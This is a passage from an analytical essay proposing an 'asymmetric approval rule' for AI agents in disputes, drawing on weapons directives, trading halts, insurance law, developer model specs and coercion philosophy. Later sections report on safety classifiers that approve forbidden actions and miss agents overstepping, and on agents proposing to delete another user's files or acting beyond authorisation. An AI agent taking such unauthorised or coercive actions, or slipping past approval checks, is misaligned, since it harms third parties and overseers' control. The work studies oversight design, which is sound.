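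The directive's central requirement is that both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition ever since. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on such weapons, the United States explained that the right level differs by weapon and situation, and that human judgement doesn't have to mean manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon.

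The directive's requirement is much looser than an approval gate. A commander who sends a weapon into an area where it will choose its own targets may have exercised appropriate judgement, although no human approved any single attack. The retailer's equivalent would be a manager who decides on Monday that the agent may fight the carrier that week and leaves the details to the agent.

The directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must either end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. This applies the asymmetric approval rule within a single engagement, since the weapon may stop by itself but needs an operator's input to continue outside those limits.

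Under a separate provision, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not select new targets for itself if communications fail or degrade. It may still attack a target that an operator had already selected. The human's last decision therefore stays in force when contact is lost, whereas a bomber crew that heard nothing had to give up the attack.

The asymmetric approval rule doesn't settle which of these an agent should follow. If the manager approves a flood at 2:05 and the agent loses touch with her at 2:07, it could carry on like the drone or stop like the bomber. Stopping seems better in most commercial disputes, because she may have learned at 2:08 that the carrier's traffic was a fault, and the agent can restart the flood later if she still wants it.

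### The exceptions for fast attacks

A group of senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before the military fields it. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review.

| Kind of weapon | Example | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A homing missile that an operator fires at a chosen ship | No |
| Autonomous but supervised, defending a base, ship or vehicle against a time-critical or saturation attack | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | No |
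| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment | Some kinds of electronic jamming | No |
| Other autonomous weapons | A drone that searches an area and attacks the tanks it finds | Yes |

The defensive exemption exists because a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and in a saturation attack too many arrive together for people to pick them out one at a time. In these cases the weapon may select and engage targets on its own, but it may target equipment and not people. An operator must supervise it and be able to intervene, and the requirement for appropriate human judgement still applies.

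This exception is narrower than it sounds. The Phalanx gun on American warships, for example, fires at an incoming missile but not at the ship that launched it. In the retailer's dispute, if the carrier's program were sending junk queries to the retailer's servers, the agent could likewise discard them as they arrived without asking anyone. Flooding the carrier with queries in return would be like firing at the ship, and the exception offers no precedent for doing that without approval.

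But defence is safe only if the defender has identified the attack correctly. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. An agent that discards "junk" queries can make the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale, such as blocking a real customer.

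The exemption for non-lethal force fits the asymmetric approval rule worst. Jamming an opponent's radar kills nobody, but it can easily look like the opening of an attack. The directive treats jamming leniently because its stated purpose is to prevent unintended engagements, in which a weapon hits something its operators did not mean to hit. The asymmetric approval rule covers actions that worsen a conflict, and an action can do that even if it hits its intended target and looks harmless. The directive contains the best-known American rules on autonomy in weapons, but it doesn't apply to cyberspace capabilities, so it wouldn't cover a military AI agent that attacked an enemy's computer network. Of all military agents, these are the most similar to the retailer's.

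### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. On 10 June 2026 it finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require that human operators be able to supervise a system, intervene in or end its operation, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

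These provisions would strengthen the right to stop a weapon more than the duty to get approval before using one. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. A budget request would also cut funding by two-thirds for the office that would have to test whether the systems work as intended.

The committee's draft would ban autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. A human would therefore have to decide whether to launch, but an AI system could help choose the targets.

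None of this is law yet. In July, Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the bill to protest the war in Iran. A week later, the House passed its own version 216 to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In early December, lawmakers were still arguing over what the final bill should contain (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026).

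In June, the Senate committee still based its text on the 2023 version of the directive. A month later, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions should be updated because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

International rules are further off. The main talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding what kind of agreement it would be. By September 2026, more than 70 states had accepted the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

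A review conference in Geneva that November could have started negotiations on a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and other states opposed this. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts instead got two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an agreement. The states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

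The states disagree about whether they need new law. Russia holds that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Most of the participating governments replied that states wrote those laws without automated targeting in mind. Even a treaty on the majority's terms would be only a partial model for the asymmetric approval rule, because the talks concern machines that select and attack targets, not agents that threaten an opponent or give away too much to appease one.

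### Agents that act many times a minute

The full Minuteman launch procedure is practical only because crews almost never carry it out, so at best it suits an agent's rarest and most harmful moves. Suppose the retailer's agent makes 30 moves a minute, or 1,800 an hour, and 1% of them need approval. The manager would get 18 requests an hour, and at two minutes each, they would take up 36 minutes of every hour. Ten such agents would create six hours of reviewing every hour, and requiring a second approver would double the work.

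The directive's limits on time and area are more practical for a fast agent. The manager could approve a flood of up to 2,000 queries a second against the one shared service until 2:25. The agent could then adjust its traffic hundreds of times without asking again, but it would have to stop or come back to her when it reached a limit. Approving the whole operation instead of each step would give her less control than the asymmetric approval rule seems to offer, but more than clicking "approve" every three minutes would.

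A missile launch is also a single, unmistakable event, but many escalations by software are not. Suppose the agent starts at its agreed share of 500 queries a second and raises its rate by 1% every minute. No single increase looks like an attack, but after an hour the agent is sending about 908 queries a second, slightly more than the carrier was sending when the dispute began. An approval gate that checked each increase separately would let all 60 through, so it also has to track the total increase, which nuclear procedures don't show how to do.

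The power to stop carries over best to AI agents. Any Minuteman centre can object to a launch that only one other centre has voted for. A company can give the same power to every employee on duty and to several monitoring programs with little downside, because a wrong objection usually causes only a delay. But humans react slowly compared with agents. If the agent sends 2,000 junk queries a second and the manager takes 20 seconds to notice and stop it, 40,000 have already gone out. A monitoring program can react sooner, and an approval that expires automatically doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem.

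## Which civilian rules let a machine stop but not act against someone?

Civilian institutions let machines stop things long before AI agents existed. Futures exchanges let software suspend trading. California lets an insurer's software approve treatment but not refuse it. AI developers now want their models to decline or pause rather than take drastic steps without permission. These rules resemble the asymmetric approval rule, though none sets exactly the same limit on what a machine may do alone.

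### Trading halts

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in the flash crash. It began in the E-Mini, a futures contract used to bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A fund manager had set an algorithm to sell a very large number of these contracts. The algorithm sold about 35,000 of them, worth roughly $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarises the official findings. Long-term investors as a group sold a net 80,000 or so in that time and bought only about 50,000. The price fell by more than 5% in the last four and a half minutes of that period.

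At 2:45:28, software at CME, the exchange that runs the E-Mini market, paused trading for five seconds. Many traders leave stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a set level. In a sharp fall, each of these sales can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. The software halts trading when this chain reaction would carry the price past a fixed limit. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders (CME Group, 2010).

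Nobody had to approve the pause or the restart. At 2:45:33 the exchange's computers began matching orders again. Selling pressure had eased and buyers came back, and over the next twenty-odd minutes the futures recovered their losses.

CME credits the pause with the rally, but it has an obvious interest in thinking so. The pause didn't stop the original seller, the fund manager's algorithm, which kept selling until 2:51. More likely it helped by giving potential buyers, many of them also programs, time to register the low price. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to do that. An advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

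The pause also covered only futures. Individual shares were collapsing at about the same time, and a few, including those of the consulting firm Accenture, sold for a penny. The New York Stock Exchange had its own brake, which switched a fast-moving stock from automatic trading to slower trading by people on the floor. Other exchanges had no such brake and kept trading, so orders went to them instead. The New York exchange and Nasdaq argued afterwards over whether this made the falls worse. That June the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule requiring every US exchange to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

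People, not machines, made the decision that day to cancel trades. Exchange officials cancelled more than 20,000 share trades, all at prices more than 60% away from where the stock had traded shortly before. Cancelling a trade takes a bargain away from whoever got it, so this was the nearest thing in the episode to acting against someone. CME's executive chairman, Duffy (2010), told a Senate committee that his exchanges had not cancelled or re-priced any trades.

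Automatic halts can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the rule's fourth day, prices fell 5%, trading stopped, and the fall reached 7% almost as soon as trading resumed. The market closed after less than half an hour of trading in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said traders had rushed to sell before the next halt could prevent them from selling.

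### Automated denials of care

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, allows them to use software for this but forbids the software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may make those decisions.

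Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to cover twelve sessions of physiotherapy. The insurer's software can approve the request at once if it meets the insurer's clinical criteria. If it doesn't, the software has to pass the request to a clinician. It can't deny the request or cut the twelve sessions to six.

The text of SB 1120 leaves some doubt about whether software may approve care on its own. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) that only a clinician may make a "medical necessity determination", and an approval is arguably one. But the explicit ban covers only denial, delay and modification, and the bill's author described its purpose in the same terms on the California State Senate website. California had also long allowed only clinicians to refuse care but placed no such limit on approvals, which clerks could give. SB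 1120 extended that arrangement to software.

The state senate passed the bill 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024). In 2025, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws with similar aims but different wording. Nebraska forbids an insurer to use AI as the sole basis for a denial, so a clinician can still sign a denial the software recommends. Texas forbids an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part.

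The wording of the law matters because a clinician can sign a refusal with almost no review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, with the help of a program that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and procedures. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna replied that the system kept nobody from getting care because it dealt with payment after treatment. A doctor had still formally decided every case, so a law requiring only a doctor's decision would have changed nothing.

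It is much harder to tell whether SB 1120 has reduced wrongful denials. Insurers in California denied about a quarter of all claims in the year before it took effect, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). But that figure includes denials by people and denials for reasons such as missing paperwork, so it could stay the same even if the law worked, or fall for reasons unrelated to software.

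California forbids an insurer's AI from delaying treatment without human approval, which is the most useful detail here for an AI agent in a conflict. The asymmetric approval rule always allows a pause because it spares the opponent, but an insurer's pause harms the person waiting for treatment. A rule that allowed stopping without approval in every setting would wrongly allow that delay.

### What AI developers ask of their models

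AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use some of them in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic wants from its model Claude, and puts safety ahead of ethics and helpfulness. Safety here mainly means that Claude should not undermine the people who legitimately oversee it. If one of them tells Claude to stop, it should not resist, even if it is confident that it is right.

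Claude may still object by raising concerns, asking for further authorisation or declining to take part, but Anthropic wants its refusals to aim at staying out of something, not at steering the outcome. For now Anthropic asks Claude to more or less rule out reporting serious wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement on when to do so. This asymmetry between abstaining and intervening overlaps with the one between de-escalation and escalation, but they aren't the same, since an agent can also intervene in a friendly way.

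Anthropic does not treat stopping as harmless either. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and they generally prefer judgement to fixed rules. They make exceptions where mistakes are severe, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The first two conditions fit an agent that is deciding whether to retaliate, so a fixed requirement for human approval is consistent with Anthropic's approach. The third is a problem for the half of the asymmetric approval rule that lets the agent de-escalate on its own, since an agent with full discretion over concessions is an obvious target for manipulation.

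OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the user and the model to share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend, and when it must pause for approval. The model needs explicit authorisation for high-risk activities such as hacking, deception and acquiring resources. It must not act as an enforcer of laws or morality. If two of the most basic rules conflict, it should default to inaction.

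Every such agreement also needs a shutdown timer, after which the model must stop until someone confirms a new one. When CME's timer ran out, by contrast, trading resumed. The designer has to choose between these two designs for an agent that has paused in the middle of a dispute. Under the asymmetric approval rule, the timer can end a flood of queries but can't restart one.

OpenAI's approach differs most from the asymmetric approval rule in its example of a quarrel between colleagues. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest ways to approach that person, but it must never message the colleague on its own to resolve the matter. Even a conciliatory message would be an action on the user's behalf that the user didn't request.

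In the dispute over the address-lookup service, the two approaches would treat concessions differently. Suppose the retailer's manager has told her agent to keep the checkout running and has said nothing about disputes.

| Move by the retailer's agent | Asymmetric approval rule | OpenAI's 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back less urgent queries | Free | Probably free, since it is minor and easy to reverse |
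| Offer the carrier 600 queries for the day | Free | Probably needs approval, since it gives away something the manager never put in scope |
| Threaten to publish late-delivery figures | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Flood the service with junk queries | Needs approval | Needs approval |

Under OpenAI's rules, an agent needs the user's authorisation both to escalate a conflict and to de-escalate it. This protects the retailer from an agent that concedes too much. It protects the carrier less, because a manager who wanted an aggressive agent could authorise much of that behaviour in advance, within OpenAI's limits on harm.

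OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec more than once. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the version of 29 October 2026 rests on five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI added that the model should actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and should not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act. It also moved the instruction to control side effects to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases, which would include an agent being unable to tell a software fault from an attack.

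Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026, for the models it builds in-house. It intends the 37-page document to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Of the three companies, Microsoft says most bluntly that it prefers a failed task to an unauthorised success, but it had not yet trained any model on the draft.

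These rules describe what the companies want. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow its rules, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. Anthropic's *Alignment* page links to an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude, some of them during the company's internal use. A developer's rule against drastic action is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than an exchange's halt, which is built into the system that matches orders.

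### Who bears the cost of waiting?

No one attacks an insurer while a clinician reviews a case. The insurer loses almost nothing by waiting, but the patient may lose a lot, so lawmakers have set deadlines for the review. California normally gives insurers five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the case is urgent. In Michigan, a request counts as granted if the insurer misses its deadline. The asymmetric approval rule also favours the other party when no answer comes, because the agent must keep holding back, but in that case the other party may be the one causing the damage.

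The insurance case also shows why a company might not adopt such a rule on its own. A company that writes its own approval rule will probably give too little weight to the harm a false alarm does to others. Suppose wrongly refusing a treatment does $9,000 of harm to the patient, and paying for a needless one wastes $1,000. By the threshold formula for striking back, the insurer should refuse only if it is more than 90% sure that the treatment is needless. But if it counts only its own money, refusing looks worthwhile at the slightest doubt. The retailer has a milder form of the same bias. If its agent floods the service by mistake, the carrier's failed deliveries affect the retailer's accounts only through how the carrier responds.

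Trading halts avoid much of this by binding everyone in the market. When CME paused the E-Mini, no trader could gain by selling during the pause. An agent that pauses in a dispute is more like the New York Stock Exchange when it slowed trading on its own while rival exchanges continued. Even if the retailer's agent holds back all its queries, the carrier can continue at 900 a second.

The company that runs the address service could impose the closest equivalent to a market-wide halt. It could cap each account at 500 queries as soon as total demand passed 1,000, and lift the cap when demand fell. Neither agent would have to guess the other's motives or make a concession, and no manager would have to intervene. This works only where both sides depend on a neutral operator that can enforce the limit, which two agents bargaining over a contract by email would not have.

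## Which moves should need a human's approval?

The asymmetric approval rule is harder to enforce than a cap of 500 queries, which a program can enforce by counting. The rule requires a judgment about whether an agent's next move is coercive, and the wording alone is rarely enough to tell. For example, "Pay us $5,000 or your parcels stay in the depot" is a normal commercial demand if the retailer still owes the carrier for the delivery, but extortion if the retailer has already paid.

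### Threats, offers and baselines

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the most influential analysis of coercion in 1969. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, P coerces Q into not doing something if:

- P wants to keep Q from doing it and sends Q a message;
- according to the message, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive to Q than not doing it;
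- Q finds the message credible;
- Q holds back, partly to make that consequence less likely.

An approval gate applies before Q reacts, so it must treat a threat that fails like one that works. Kiener notes in *Coercion* that theorists who study the coercer's conduct often drop the requirement that the threat succeed. Nozick's account of coercion excludes direct force, so it doesn't cover a flood of junk queries sent without any message, but the asymmetric approval rule has to.

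In both threats and offers, P will do something if and only if Q acts in a certain way. A robber will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her purse, and a travel agent will withhold a holiday unless the customer pays. To tell threats from offers, we compare the outcome Q likes less with a baseline, which is what Q could otherwise expect. The robber is making a threat, because a passer-by who keeps her purse gets hurt, which wouldn't normally happen. The travel agent is making an offer, since a customer who doesn't pay has no holiday, as before.

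"Could otherwise expect" is ambiguous, though. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so the proposal is a threat.

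Nozick's test gives the right answer for the slave but a strange one for the carrier. Suppose the carrier has taken 900 queries a second every afternoon for a month, and the retailer's agent now proposes to enforce the agreed 500 unless the carrier pays for the excess. This is a threat compared with the past month but an offer to sell compared with the agreement. The carrier would prefer the past month as the baseline, so under the test, a month of overuse would turn the retailer's enforcement of its own contract into coercion.

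Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to count in every case, which makes this problem worse. Workers would like to be paid without working, and customers would like free electricity. The Encyclopedia points out that, on Gorr's view, an employer who proposes to fire shirkers is making a coercive threat, and so is a utility that proposes to cut off people who don't pay.

Alan Wertheimer counts a proposal as a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, which often means violating its rights. This baseline is more practical for an AI agent because an agent can look up a contract more easily than it can find out what a carrier wants. Wertheimer adds that a threat coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. That condition may suit a court deciding whether to enforce a contract, but in an approval gate it would let an agent send any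 threat it judged minor.

A baseline of rights still misses some threats. Kiener describes someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. The threat is illegitimate even though reporting a crime is legitimate. The retailer's threat to publish the carrier's late-delivery figures is similar, because the retailer may be free to publish them. On many accounts, a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" is using coercion even when fully justified. The retailer's agent should therefore need a human's approval to make a threat, even if it concludes that it is in the right.

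Offers can also involve coercion. David Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone from building boats. He calls the offer coercive, while others would say that stopping the boats is the coercive act. The second view is more useful here. If the retailer's agent reserved all the spare capacity on the address service and then offered to sell some to the carrier at ten times the price, the manager would need to review the reservation, because it creates most of the pressure before the agent sends the offer.

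### Two sides with different ladders

A company might try to avoid these arguments by ranking every possible move from mild to severe and requiring approval above a certain level. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn drew up the most famous such ranking in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. His "escalation ladder" has 44 rungs and six thresholds. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), it starts with an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and ends with "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has. The lowest three rungs are moves such as diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations, according to Prospect.

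Kahn meant the ladder to help people think about crises, not to serve as a template for every one (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2022). The main difficulty with using it as a template is that the other side may have a different ladder. Tow (2026) argues in *What Kahn Got Wrong* that Kahn's model assumes opponents similar enough to read each other's signals the same way.

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold "considered significant by one or more of the participants". Only one participant has to consider the threshold significant, so a party can escalate without knowing it, which RAND calls inadvertent escalation. The Air Force asked for the study after a 2004 war game escalated out of control and surprised both the players and the people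 running it.

Even people on the same side can disagree about how risky a move is. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some Americans supported a no-fly zone as a low-risk humanitarian mission. NATO leaders rejected it, and The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* explains that the zone would have exposed units to enemy fire and made escalation hard to control.

The retailer would probably rank a junk flood as a more serious escalation than publishing the late-delivery figures, because the flood breaks the address service's rules and the figures are true. If it set the threshold for human approval between the two, its agent could publish the figures without asking, even though the carrier might mind that more than the flood.

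RAND's advice on inadvertent escalation is to clarify the thresholds. The two companies could tell each other in advance which acts they would treat as attacks. But a carrier that knows exactly where the line is can stay just below it, for instance by splitting one large demand into several small ones. Another RAND report describes how rivals of the United States, such as Russia and Iran, exploited its thresholds for a major war by acting below them.

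### Four tests

Four questions deal with most of these difficulties:

1. Would the move leave the other side worse off than the baseline?
2. Does the harm depend on whether the other side complies?
3. Can the agent undo the move?
4. How will the other side probably read it?

The baseline is what the other side is entitled to under its contracts and the law. The agent needs approval for any move that would leave the other side worse off than that, even if the agent makes no demand, because it could be acting purely out of revenge.

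An agent needs human approval to say that its side will harm the other party if they don't comply, even when its side has a right to do what it announces. As in the earlier definition of a threat, the exception is an act that the agent's side has its own reasons to carry out, such as switching to a cheaper carrier if the price doesn't come down.

An agent should need approval for any move it can't undo, whether hostile or friendly, and for any coercive move, even a reversible one. Some software already lets reversibility excuse actions it should block. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the model that approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This permission checker rates how clearly the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. It rated 30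 forbidden actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, but still approved 16 of them. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation described the action as reversible, limited or small.

How the other side will read a move is the hardest of the four to judge, so it should be used only to add moves to the list that needs approval. It also can't apply to refusals. Otherwise the carrier could announce that it would treat any refusal as an attack, and the retailer's agent would need a manager's permission to refuse.

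### Hard cases

The table applies the tests to six moves by the retailer's agent.

| Move | Worse than baseline? | Depends on compliance? | Can be undone? | Likely reading | Needs approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to give the carrier 600 queries | No | No | Yes | Firm | No |
| Warn that the address service suspends accounts that exceed their share | No | Yes, but the service decides | Partly | Helpful or menacing | No, if true |
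| Block junk traffic at the retailer's own servers | No | No | Yes | Defensive | No |
| Break into the carrier's system to stop the traffic | Yes | No | Perhaps not | Attack | Yes |
| Withhold a payment that is due | Yes | Usually | Mostly | Pressure | Yes |
| Stop answering messages | Usually not | No | Yes | Unclear | Only if the carrier relies on the answers |

The agent must be able to refuse a demand without approval. The carrier is entitled to 500 queries, and it still has them if the retailer refuses its demand for 600. If refusals needed approval, the agent could accept a demand immediately but would have to wait to refuse one, and the carrier would soon learn to make its demands when the manager was unavailable.

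The warning about the address service doesn't need approval because the service would suspend the carrier whatever the retailer did. In Nozick's analysis, a coercer says that it will bring about the consequence itself. If the service acts only on complaints, and the retailer's agent would be the one complaining, the same sentence is a threat. The agent also shouldn't use a false warning to avoid the approval requirement. Philosophers may hesitate to call that coercion, but it works on the carrier in much the same way.

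Blocking junk traffic doesn't violate the carrier's rights, but breaking into its computers does, even if the agent does so only to switch off the faulty program. The break-in is probably also a crime in most countries. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar boundary. Auto mode lets the coding agent Claude Code work without asking its user about each step, while a classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

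However, a move can need approval even if it touches only the retailer's own equipment. Suppose the carrier's contract lets it collect its list of parcels from one of the retailer's servers each morning. The agent may block the junk queries that reach that server, but it would need approval to shut the carrier out completely, because the carrier would lose access it was promised.

Whether the agent may withhold a payment also depends on the contract. If the retailer owes $40,000 on Friday for last month's deliveries, holding the money back to get a better share of the address service is coercive. If the retailer believes $3,000 of the bill is wrong, and the contract allows it to hold back disputed amounts, the agent may hold back only the $3,000. The agent may also decline to place next month's order, since the carrier had no right to it. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises the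 philosopher Harry Frankfurt's similar point that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer.

Going silent usually takes nothing from the carrier, but the carrier can easily misread it. OODA Loop warns that adversaries may infer intentions from policies or actions that are unauthorised or unrelated to the crisis. If the retailer's agent stops replying at 2:15 because of routine maintenance, the carrier's agent may conclude that it is preparing an attack. The retailer's agent can prevent most such misreadings by saying it will be back at three o'clock. If the carrier's drivers rely on hourly messages from the agent to plan their routes, silence harms them, so the agent should get human approval before it stops the messages.

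### De-escalation that needs approval

Some friendly moves should need a human's approval too, such as switching off a defence that other people rely on. Suppose the retailer runs websites for 40 small shops, and a single filter protects them all from junk traffic. The carrier complains that the filter is slowing down its order updates. Switching it off would calm the carrier but leave the shops exposed. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier blocks by default actions that weaken a system's defences, such as disabling its logs, or that change shared resources the agent didn't create. These are among more than twenty default rules, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

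A second kind is a concession that burdens somebody else. The retailer's agent might offer the carrier 100 queries a second that belong to a third customer of the address service, or let it deliver parcels two days late without compensating the people waiting for them. Agents can do this without ill intent. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a user asked a coding agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the permission checker approved because nobody had specified whose files were off limits.

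Permanent concessions also need approval, but an agent may not know which ones are permanent. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of a web-browsing agent, run before the company added safeguards. On 100 typical tasks, the agent made 13 mistakes that caused some trouble. Eight were easily reversed within minutes, but the others included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

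As with a sent email, the agent can't take back an offer once the carrier has accepted it. The simplest protection is an expiry time. The agent can safely offer "600 queries until midnight" without asking, but the same offer with no expiry time might bind the retailer for years.

Under these limits, the agent can make a concession without approval only if it is temporary and gives up only what belongs to the agent's own side. The agent can still calm a dispute in many ways, such as pausing, slowing down, lending capacity for an afternoon or proposing a call between the two managers.

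### How often would the gate be wrong?

How well the four tests work depends on how accurately they are applied. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 moves, of which 100 are coercive, and a classifier selects which ones go to a human. If it catches 90% of the coercive moves and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, the manager gets 585 requests, of which 90 are real cases and 495 are false alarms. The other 10 coercive moves go through without approval.

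Even with these error rates, only 15% of the requests are for coercive moves. At 30 moves a minute, the agent would make its 10,000 moves in about five and a half hours, but the manager would need 19.5 hours to review the requests at two minutes each. She might start approving by habit long before the end. If only 10 of the 10,000 moves were coercive, she would receive about 509 requests, 9 of them for coercive moves.

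Published error rates vary greatly. The next table applies some of them to the same 10,000 moves. These rates all come from tests on coding agents, so they are only a rough guide to how well a classifier would recognise threats in a negotiation.

| Classifier | Coercive moves caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical (90% and 5%) | 90 | 10 | 495 |
| Claude Code, fast filter only | 93 | 7 | 842 |
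| Claude Code, both stages | 83 | 17 | 40 |
| Qwen Code, rules not stated | 20 | 80 | 2,871 |
| Qwen Code, rules stated | 80 | 20 | 198 |
| Jev 1.14, one-sentence rules | 93–97 | 3–7 | 3,029 |
| Jev 1.14, rules with examples | About 99 | About 1 | 475 |

The Claude Code figures are Anthropic's own. The classifier has a fast filter that flags anything suspicious and a second stage that reasons about whatever was flagged. Anthropic tested for false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work but tested for misses on only 52 real examples of the agent overstepping, so the miss figure of 17 is much less certain than the false-alarm figure of 40. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

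Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's coding agent Qwen Code on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission vague. On the original requests, the three checkers missed 67–92% of the forbidden actions and had false alarm rates of 10–42%. When the researchers added a sentence to each request specifying what the agent was allowed to touch, misses fell to 8–26% and false alarms to 2–3%. The table uses Qwen Code because its results on the original requests were between those of the other two.

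Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so most of the original misses weren't failures of reasoning. More powerful models didn't solve the problem. One cut Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 cases to 1 of 24, but only because it refused to judge the harder cases and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

The baseline problem recurs here, because a classifier can't tell whether the retailer's agent is taking something from the carrier unless someone has specified what the carrier is entitled to. Writing this down also helps the agent. When Yang and colleagues had the agents redo the tasks with the added sentences, the agents didn't propose a single forbidden action in 384 runs. But those sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A company's own description of a messy contract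 would have gaps.

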